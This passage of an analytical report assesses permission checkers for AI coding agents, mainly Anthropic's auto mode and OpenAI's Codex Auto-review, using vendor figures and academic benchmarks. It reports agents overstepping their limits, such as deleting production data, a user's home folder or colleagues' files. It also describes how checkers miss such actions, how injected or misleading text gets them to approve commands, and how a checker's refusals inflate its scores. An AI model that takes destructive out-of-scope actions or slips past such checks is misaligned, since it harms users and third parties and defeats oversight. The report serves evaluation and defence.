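Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without review because these actions don't change anything. It also allows most edits inside the project folder without review, since users can inspect and undo them with version control. These exemptions save time but leave some actions unchecked. PocketOS's agent found the token it used by reading a file, which auto mode's checker would not normally have reviewed, but the checker would have reviewed the later deletion request.

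Users can also set rules that approve particular commands in advance. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any code, such as one that permits every Python command. It keeps narrow rules, such as one that permits a project's test command. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive option through unreviewed. It offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the checker, but this adds some delay.

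If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker can judge the script's contents, because the agent wrote them in a tool call. It generally can't judge the contents of a script that was already in the project, because they would reach the agent as a tool result, which the checker doesn't see. In that case, it has to judge the command by its name and the user's request.

### The March results

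Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
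| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for accidents, but it is also the least certain, because it represents only about nine misses in 52. One way to find the true miss rates, *p*, that are compatible with this result is to keep those within 1.96 standard errors of it, which gives a 95% confidence interval:

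|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 52)

This is true for values of *p* from about 9% to 30%, so the checker could miss between one in 11 and nearly one in three such actions. The larger sample of synthetic leaks gives a narrower range, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but how informative that range is depends on the attacks that Anthropic generated.

The range for overeager actions accounts for chance but not for problems with the sample. Somebody had noticed each of the 52 actions, so the sample leaves out any that were too subtle to be noticed, and the checker may do worse on those. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the fast filter and to choose what the checker would receive, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

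The 0.4% false-alarm rate is low compared with the detectors covered so far. But if one call in 1,000 were out of scope, only about one block in six would be correct. This low precision is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. False alarms can still matter in long sessions. An agent that made 5,000 calls would have 20 wrongly blocked on average, enough to bring back the approval requests that auto mode was meant to replace.

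### Why it missed overeager actions

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker treated this as consent to a force-push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the checker treated that approval as covering the new action too.

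The checker already recognized the commands as dangerous, so a more detailed list of dangerous commands wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions but found no fix "that doesn't cost more than it gains". Requiring explicit consent for every risky step would stop more of these actions but also bring back many of the interruptions.

Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has switched approvals off, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

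### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

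The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught six. At their level of attention, adding human review after the checker would have made almost no difference.

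These testers may not represent developers working on their own projects well. They had no customers or data to lose, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A developer is also more likely to recognise the name of a live database. These differences suggest developers would catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a developer working unobserved.

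The effect of repetition probably carries over to developers. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of this decline may have another cause, since testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests. But even at the start, the testers' 17% was far below auto mode's 89%, so fatigue can't be the only reason they did badly.

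The commands also favoured the checker because they were clearly dangerous, and its known weakness is actions that the user has almost authorised. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The March false-alarm rate suggests few, but Anthropic has since changed the checker. The experiment is strong evidence that auto mode is safer than a developer who approves commands without paying attention, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safer than a careful developer.

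### Flagged sessions and a test by Apollo Research

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

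Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm. Auto mode sessions could have been flagged more often if they were longer and contained more to flag. Users also chose their own mode, and those in auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's experiment but adds little evidence to it.

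A two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker on harder cases. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved the checker. Apollo repeated the test with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The improved checker caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

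The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied. If the original miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, the new one would be nearly 8%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the checker's weaknesses.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reasons for it. OpenAI employees also disliked approval requests, and a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

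Codex runs actions inside its sandbox without review. Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as to reach a blocked website or change a file elsewhere. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

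The reviewer is also a Codex agent, and it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch. Unlike the checker in Anthropic's March design, it receives the reviewed agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look up missing information without changing anything. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but a planted instruction in a tool output could also reach it.

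OpenAI's figures for Auto-review are from April:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
| All synthetic injections, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% refused |

The 99.1% implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% on these requests, if users were right to approve them all. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the sandbox had already removed the most routine actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the missed injections in the last row weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision to allow them. The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but it falls within the 9% to 30% range for Anthropic's result, and OpenAI's examples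 were synthetic while Anthropic's were real.

In its own tests, OpenAI found cases in which text could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer can't stop harm inside the sandbox.

In July, users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when Codex had full access to the machine, with the sandbox and Auto-review both off (quoted in Willison, 2026). In many cases, the agent mistakenly deleted the user's home folder instead of a temporary one. Sottiaux's account doesn't show how often Auto-review would have prevented these deletions.

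### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against indirect prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had no prior access to and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so that figure may be out of date.

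In this test, with approvals switched off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode can't have prevented more than about two successful attacks. The test shows that these models resist this set of attacks, but it provides very little evidence about how well the checker works.

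In Codex with full access, GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 19.03%, more than three times the rate with Auto-review. Part of the difference may be due to the sandbox, because full access removes the sandbox as well as Auto-review.

A model that recognises an attack once will probably recognise it again if the text and task stay the same, so running one attack ten times isn't equivalent to trying ten different attacks. Successes clustered strongly in another Anthropic test, described in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model. Anthropic made 200 injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the probe switched on, about 14 of the 8,000 attempts (0.18%) succeeded. These successes affected only four scenarios, whereas they would have affected about 12 if they had been spread at random.

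A common rule of thumb for zero successes puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at three divided by the number of independent trials. If the 720 attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. If the ten repeats of each scenario always had the same result, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure lies between the two. Possible dependence between repeats also makes the 5.83% rate for Codex less certain than 720 attempts would suggest, because the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios.

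Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same simple set of browser tools. In some tasks the tools returned text, and in others the agent worked with screenshots of a browser. Anthropic doesn't say how many scenarios, if any, involved a repository. An attack planted in a web page may have to divert the agent from its task, for example from reading the page to sending money. In a repository, a planted instruction can look like part of the task, as the request to install a package did at Cline. Zero successful attacks with browser tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist instructions planted in bug reports and READMEs.

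Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none was tailored to the newer models or to auto mode. Even the 4% limit applies only to similar attacks. In the system card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

### Anthropic's tests with fewer safeguards

The Opus 5 system card has better evidence of what the safeguards add, because some of the models did badly without them. The coding test used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that had practised against earlier models in the same scenarios. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, another of its agents, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios.

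| Test and model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | Probe only |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | Probe only |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | Probe only |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | Auto mode |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | Auto mode |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | Auto mode |

These figures are for models with extended reasoning switched on. In the coding test, the probe stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against the two Opus models, but it made almost no difference for Mythos 5. Even with the probe, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in four of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic didn't include the permission checker in that test, so we don't know whether it would have blocked the resulting actions.

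Auto mode made a much larger difference in the browser test. Without safeguards, attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios, compared with one scenario with auto mode on. Claude Cowork always runs the probe in normal use, so this comparison exaggerates what a customer would gain by switching auto mode on. It also doesn't separate the checker's effect from the probe's.

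### Calls for independent confirmation

Willison (2026), who coined the term "lethal trifecta", accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. Willison wants "more independent confirmation" of the prompt injection results, and doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious package that looks like a normal part of a project's setup.

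Later in August, a security researcher reported that an attack outside the tested set had succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default, it said that the mode "does not eliminate risk" because it depends on classifiers, and recommended that users still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also tells users in the current documentation not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

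## Independent tests of permission checkers

Outside researchers have measured much higher miss rates for permission checkers than the companies that make them have. In an academic test of Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026, 81% of the agent's out-of-scope actions went ahead. In November, another team ran the same tasks on three products, whose checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions they reviewed.

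Both tests used requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Most of the actions counted as out of scope in November broke unstated rules. When the researchers added those rules to the requests, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions.

### 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AmPermBench, a benchmark built from four routine jobs: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting faulty services, and deleting artifacts (stored files left over from experiments). Each job has 32 versions. The wording varies from a direct command to a hint that a stale job "could use attention". The target varies from one named object to a range of ticket numbers that matches several. The setting is either low-risk, such as a development queue, or high-risk, such as a production queue.

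Each request has a reference answer listing the objects the agent may change. These objects must match the ticket numbers, belong to the user and be in the right environment. The test environment also contains similar objects that the agent must leave alone, such as another person's job for the same ticket.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in Claude Code with auto mode on, in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labelled each action by comparing it with the reference answer. A person independently labelled 50 of them and agreed with Opus on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

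### Actions that never reached the checker

Auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without review, so the checker received only 160 of the 253 actions.

| | Out of scope, allowed | Out of scope, blocked | Permitted, allowed | Permitted, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the checker (160) | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| File edits, not reviewed (93) | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| All actions (253) | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

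Overall, 115 of the 142 out-of-scope actions went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%. Of the 91 out-of-scope actions the checker reviewed, it missed 64 (70.3%). Its false-alarm rate was 31.9% (22 of 69).

The 51 unreviewed actions are a failure of coverage, and 49 of them came from artifact cleanup. The benchmark kept its list of stored files in a file inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the storage tool it expected, it edited the list directly. In most companies, editing a local file wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage, so the benchmark probably exaggerates this gap. But some projects contain files that control live systems. There, being able to undo an edit with version control is less reassuring, because the change may take effect before anyone looks at it.

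The checker's own errors account for more of the 81% miss rate than the file edits it didn't review. If it had reviewed every file edit and done as well on them as on other actions, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

The checker also blocked permitted actions (32%) slightly more often than out-of-scope ones (30%), so a block did not indicate that an action had exceeded the user's permission. The checker seems to have responded to how risky an action looked. Across all 253 actions, the miss rate fell from 88% in low-risk areas to 75% in high-risk ones, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. The checker blocked 13 of 40 permitted service restarts, although the agent sometimes retried a blocked restart, which inflates that count.

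Auto mode therefore made little difference. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with approvals switched off.

### Why this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%

Ji and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two tests used different kinds of tasks. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from ordinary sessions, whereas AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden objects side by side and describes them vaguely, so nearly every task tests the boundary of what the user allowed.

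Anthropic's own misses support this explanation, since most of those it examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to. AmPermBench consists almost entirely of that kind of decision, so a high miss rate is expected.

The 70.3% figure is the better one to compare with Anthropic's, because both cover only actions the checker judged. Neither predicts how often auto mode fails in daily use, which depends on how many requests are as vague as those in the benchmark.

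### Three products on the same tasks

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AmPermBench on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. (A different Yang and colleagues compared skill scanners.) They recorded each action that reached a checker and the checker's decision. Their results exclude actions that skip the checker, so the comparable figure from the April test is 70.3%.

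The third column of this table gives a calculated 95% confidence interval, using the same method as for Anthropic's 52 actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Range for the miss rate | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35–72% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 85–97% | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 64–90% | 15 of 49 (31%) |

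None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Codex's checker approved 91% of the actions it reviewed, which explains both its high miss rate and its low false-alarm rate.

These samples are small, and the ranges understate the uncertainty because one vague request can produce several similar actions. The checkers are also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues sent Claude Code's checker the same 24 actions two more times, it missed 10 and then 16 of them.

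Readers can't rank the checkers from the table either, because each one judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent may have proposed fewer out-of-scope actions, and those may have been harder or easier to judge. The number of proposals also matters to users. Out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 of the 128 tasks in Claude Code, 24 in Qwen Code and 54 in Codex, partly because Codex's agent proposed many more of them.

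Codex was also tested in an unusual configuration, in which Auto-review had to approve any command that changed something inside the sandbox, not only requests to go outside it. OpenAI's own test of Auto-review covered different cases.

When the request named its target, the agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of requests to any product. When the request gave a range of tickets and left out the word "my", they did so in 31% of requests to Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% of requests to Codex.

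Yang and colleagues also ran 244 prompt injection cases set in banking and Slack. These cases produced no out-of-scope actions, so they could not be used to measure how often the checkers missed one. Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of the permitted actions, Qwen Code's blocked 13% and Codex's blocked 0.7%.

### Stronger models and more information

Giving the checker a stronger model did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each product's own vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35.

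Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one of 24 with the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, because of refusals rather than better judgement. The model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 among 224 permitted actions from the injection tasks.

Claude Code's and Qwen Code's checkers don't receive the results of the agent's tools, so they may not know who owns a file. To test whether this lack of information explained the checkers' errors, the researchers rebuilt Qwen Code's checking procedure to run with any model and tried nine models on 227 recorded actions. On average, the models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions with the usual information, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when details such as each object's owner and status were also added. The false-alarm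 rate fell from 25% to 16%.

The averages hide opposite effects on individual models. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. With the usual information, even the model that best separated the two kinds of action missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

### Whose files may the agent delete?

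One artifact-cleanup task shows why knowing a file's owner isn't enough to decide whether an agent may delete it. The user asks the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts for a range of tickets. Some of the matching files belong to another person. The request doesn't mention ownership, but the reference answer permits the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting one of the other person's files, and the checker approves.

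Even with information about who owned the file, the checker could still have allowed the deletion, because the user's request, read literally, covered everything for those tickets. In some teams that would be correct, because one person cleans up for everyone. To block the deletion, a checker needs to have both the information that the file belongs to somebody else and a rule that the agent may delete only the user's files. Tool outputs can show who owns a file, but they usually don't include the rule.

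Yang and colleagues examined all 143 out-of-scope actions and found that 132 broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. These rules limited whose objects the agent could change, which part of the software those objects could belong to, or which environment the agent could work in.

This finding also changes how to read the April results. Ji and colleagues call their labels objective and say they apply the limits in each prompt mechanically. But their broadest requests leave out the word "my", while the reference answers still permit only the user's own objects. So although the labels are consistent, many depend on a limit that only the benchmark's designers knew.

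### Adding the missing rules

The researchers next wrote the rules into the requests. In the artifact example, the added statement lets the agent delete only artifacts that are in the development environment, belong to the authentication component, and are owned by the user, Alex. The statement describes the permitted artifacts without listing them, so the checker still has to work out whether a particular artifact qualifies.

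The researchers then sent the same recorded actions to the same checkers, with and without the added statements.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rules added | False-alarm rate, original request | False-alarm rate, rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. Both kinds of error fell in all three products, although the drop in Codex's false alarms could be due to chance. A stricter threshold alone would have reduced misses but increased false alarms, so the checkers must have become better at distinguishing actions they should block from those they should allow.

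Tool outputs helped once the rules were explicit. In the rebuilt procedure, rules alone reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs reduced it to 2%. The outputs helped most with job cancellations, where the command may contain only a job number. Models given only the rules missed 60% of forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the tool outputs.

Other errors came from how Codex's checker weighs permission against risk. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the rules added, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly because the effects were small or reversible. The checker had already rated these 16 actions as poorly authorised, so further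 explanation from the user would not have corrected the errors.

The agents' own behaviour changed even more. The researchers reran all 128 tasks in each product with the rules included, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code, from 34% to 99% in Codex and from 21% to 49% in Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons. With no out-of-scope proposals to catch, the reruns can't measure how well the checkers would have caught one.

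Rules that users write themselves will probably not work this well. Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the reference answers, so every statement was correct and complete. A real user might forget a limit or describe it wrongly, and the researchers didn't test such errors. They cite *Intent Contracts*, a study that clarified only the terms for the environment. Its agents still acted on the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed something.

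Auto mode gives the user's own words great weight, so a mistake in them could be especially harmful. *Ajar* (2026) tested which tool calls auto mode would block by using Claude Code's system prompt to make the agent propose particular calls. When the same instructions appeared in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

Precise rules also improved results outside AmPermBench. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared 12 models that check an agent's actions against a written policy. Given definitions of the rules, 11 of the models caught 79% to 89% of violations. With examples added, they caught 95% to 99%, and their false-alarm rates, which had ranged from 1.1% to 3.0%, fell to 1.5% or less. The remaining model caught 49% of violations with definitions alone and 66% with examples.

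### Should the checker have asked?

It seems unfair to call the artifact decision an error, because a careful human colleague with the same request and list of files might also have deleted them all. On this view, the miss rates of 54% to 93% mostly reflect what the benchmark left out rather than the checkers' judgement. The large improvement after the researchers added the rules is good evidence for this.

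*SudoBench* (2026) also supports the objection. It tests agents on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that no agent, however intelligent, could tell apart without information about who may do what. Without that information, agents handled both requests correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. They carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%.

But the objection only partly excuses the checkers. Claude Code's checker has general rules of its own, and according to Ji and colleagues, one category covers actions that affect other people. The user didn't need to repeat that rule. The checker needed information showing that the file belonged to someone else, but Claude Code's design often prevents it from receiving such information.

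When a request doesn't make clear who owns a file and deleting it may be permanent, a checker can also block the deletion so that the agent asks, instead of guessing whether the user would agree. Yang and colleagues recommend seeking clarification whenever the scope is uncertain. An unclear request is a reason to be more careful about an irreversible step, because a colleague whose file is deleted is harmed just as much if nobody had mentioned the file.

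Agents don't reliably ask questions on their own. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 2,208 requests of varying vagueness, with no approval step. The share of runs in which an agent asked a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. When agents acted, they affected the wrong object or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of those runs.

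The agents in that study asked more often when the target was unclear, but the possible damage hardly affected their behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained, low-impact systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier, but they didn't test this separately.

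Permission checkers exist to spare users from constant questions, so asking more often would partly defeat their purpose. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, although the developers who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many questions their recommendation would create. If checkers asked about every action they were unsure of, users might soon approve everything again.

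The agent could ask far fewer questions if each one were about the limits of the task. In the artifact task, one answer to "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" would cover every deletion. Requests to approve each command would interrupt the user repeatedly and might never mention who owned the files.

The objection is therefore right about what the benchmark measures. Although the miss rates are poor evidence that the checkers can't apply a rule, they give a fair indication of what happens when a user makes a vague request and relies on the checker to notice what the request leaves unspecified.

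### The same operation with different permission

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by writing 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. In one, an employee issues a $75 refund on a colleague's behalf, which is permitted while the colleague's delegation, covering up to $100, is active. Each scenario has two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a guardrail that always gives the same answer is right half the time. Three security specialists labelled the 200 versions independently, and all three agreed on 186.

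The researchers tested eight guardrails on 160 of these versions, half of them forbidden. Each guardrail received the policy, the request and the evidence.

| Guardrail | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Permitted operations allowed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 |
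| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 |

Two guardrails made no mistakes, so a language model can follow authorisation when the rules and evidence are clear. Qwen3Guard performed worst. The researchers included it as a control because it looks for unsafe content and can't apply a custom policy. A refund without permission contains nothing offensive or dangerous for a content filter to detect.

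A perfect score on one test set didn't guarantee a good score on another. On 1,215 harder questions from public examples of access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Many of these questions involve indirect permission. In one, Safeguard refused to let a person view an expense claim they had submitted, even though the policy lets anyone who submits a claim edit it and anyone who can edit a claim view it.

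Jing and colleagues also found that some operations were blocked because the checker's output was unreadable. When Qwen3.5-9B had to list its evidence before giving a verdict, it allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations. But in 58 of those cases, the software couldn't read the model's output and blocked the operation by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the model still allowed no forbidden operations, and 71 permitted ones went through. In the three-product test, Claude Opus 5.5's refusals also resulted in blocks. A checker that blocks operations because it fails to return a verdict can therefore get a perfect score on a test that counts only prevented harm.

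Adding a second reviewer had mixed results. On the access-control questions, requiring approval from both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard eliminated Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B worked far better, removing 260 of 261 wrong approvals and losing only eight correct ones.

Only 11 of the 50 scenarios concern software, and none of the eight guardrails is the checker from Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code. Each case is a single decision with the relevant evidence attached, whereas in a long coding session the evidence may be scattered over hundreds of messages, or missing. *SudoBench* suggests that agents themselves use such evidence less well. Even when told what the session was allowed to do, they got only 51.8% of one group of pairs right, up from 4.9% without that statement.

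### Commands that don't reveal what they do

The guardrails in that test also received a full description of the operation, whereas a coding agent's checker often receives only a short command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project the command does only that, but in another, the same command run for the same request also deletes the source code and its history, because the project's build script is different.

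The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A checker that judges only the text has no basis for treating the two versions differently, however clearly the user states the rules.

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, 62.7% did, and auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the matching safe tasks. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it.

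Their own text-based checker was much stricter. When it could read the whole conversation, it reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it received only the command, it was less strict with both kinds of task, leaving harm at 44.1% and blocking 52.0% of the safe twins.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, lets the checker see what each command does. It runs the command in an isolated container and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. On a separate benchmark of 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval.

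The researchers designed both Caper and the set of twins, so the twins favour a system that can observe hidden effects. They also didn't test attackers who know about the trial run and could delay the damage until after it. Caper can undo only what happens inside its container, so it switches off the network during the trial. At PocketOS, where the agent deleted a volume at a cloud provider, such a trial would have shown an attempted connection but not what the request would delete.

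## Written rules compared with limits enforced outside the model

A developer who doesn't want a coding agent to publish software can write "never publish" in the agent's instructions or withhold the credential that publishing requires. The instruction works only if the model follows it, while withholding the credential prevents publishing whatever commands the model issues.

That is a strong argument for enforced limits, but there is little direct evidence on how much better they work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare a rules file with an enforced block, but the planned tests were inconclusive. Other studies show that agents follow written rules inconsistently, and enforced limits make agents fail more tasks and cost more to run.

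### Limits that don't depend on the model

Claude Code supports both written rules and enforced limits. Instructions in a CLAUDE.md file influence what the agent tries to do, but according to Anthropic they don't change what the software allows. To change that, a developer needs a permission rule, which the harness applies before a command runs. Permission rules compare the text of a command with a pattern, so they can miss a program if the agent starts it in a different way. Anthropic warns that these rules aren't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for limits that must be enforced.

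In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system restricts each shell command and every process it starts. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. Its network connections go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty, and each new domain needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the permission checker.

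Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it doesn't cover the agent's file tools or local MCP servers. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including stored passwords, unless the user blocks particular files. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed that setting. People have also found flaws in sandboxes, and Anthropic describes its own as "not a complete isolation boundary".

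A credential can itself be limited, such as a token that can read a database but not change it. Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it by giving them a placeholder. The proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to permitted destinations, so the placeholder is useless to anyone who steals it. But the agent can still misuse the credential, because its own requests to those destinations work normally. Masking the token at PocketOS would not have protected the database if Railway had been a permitted destination.

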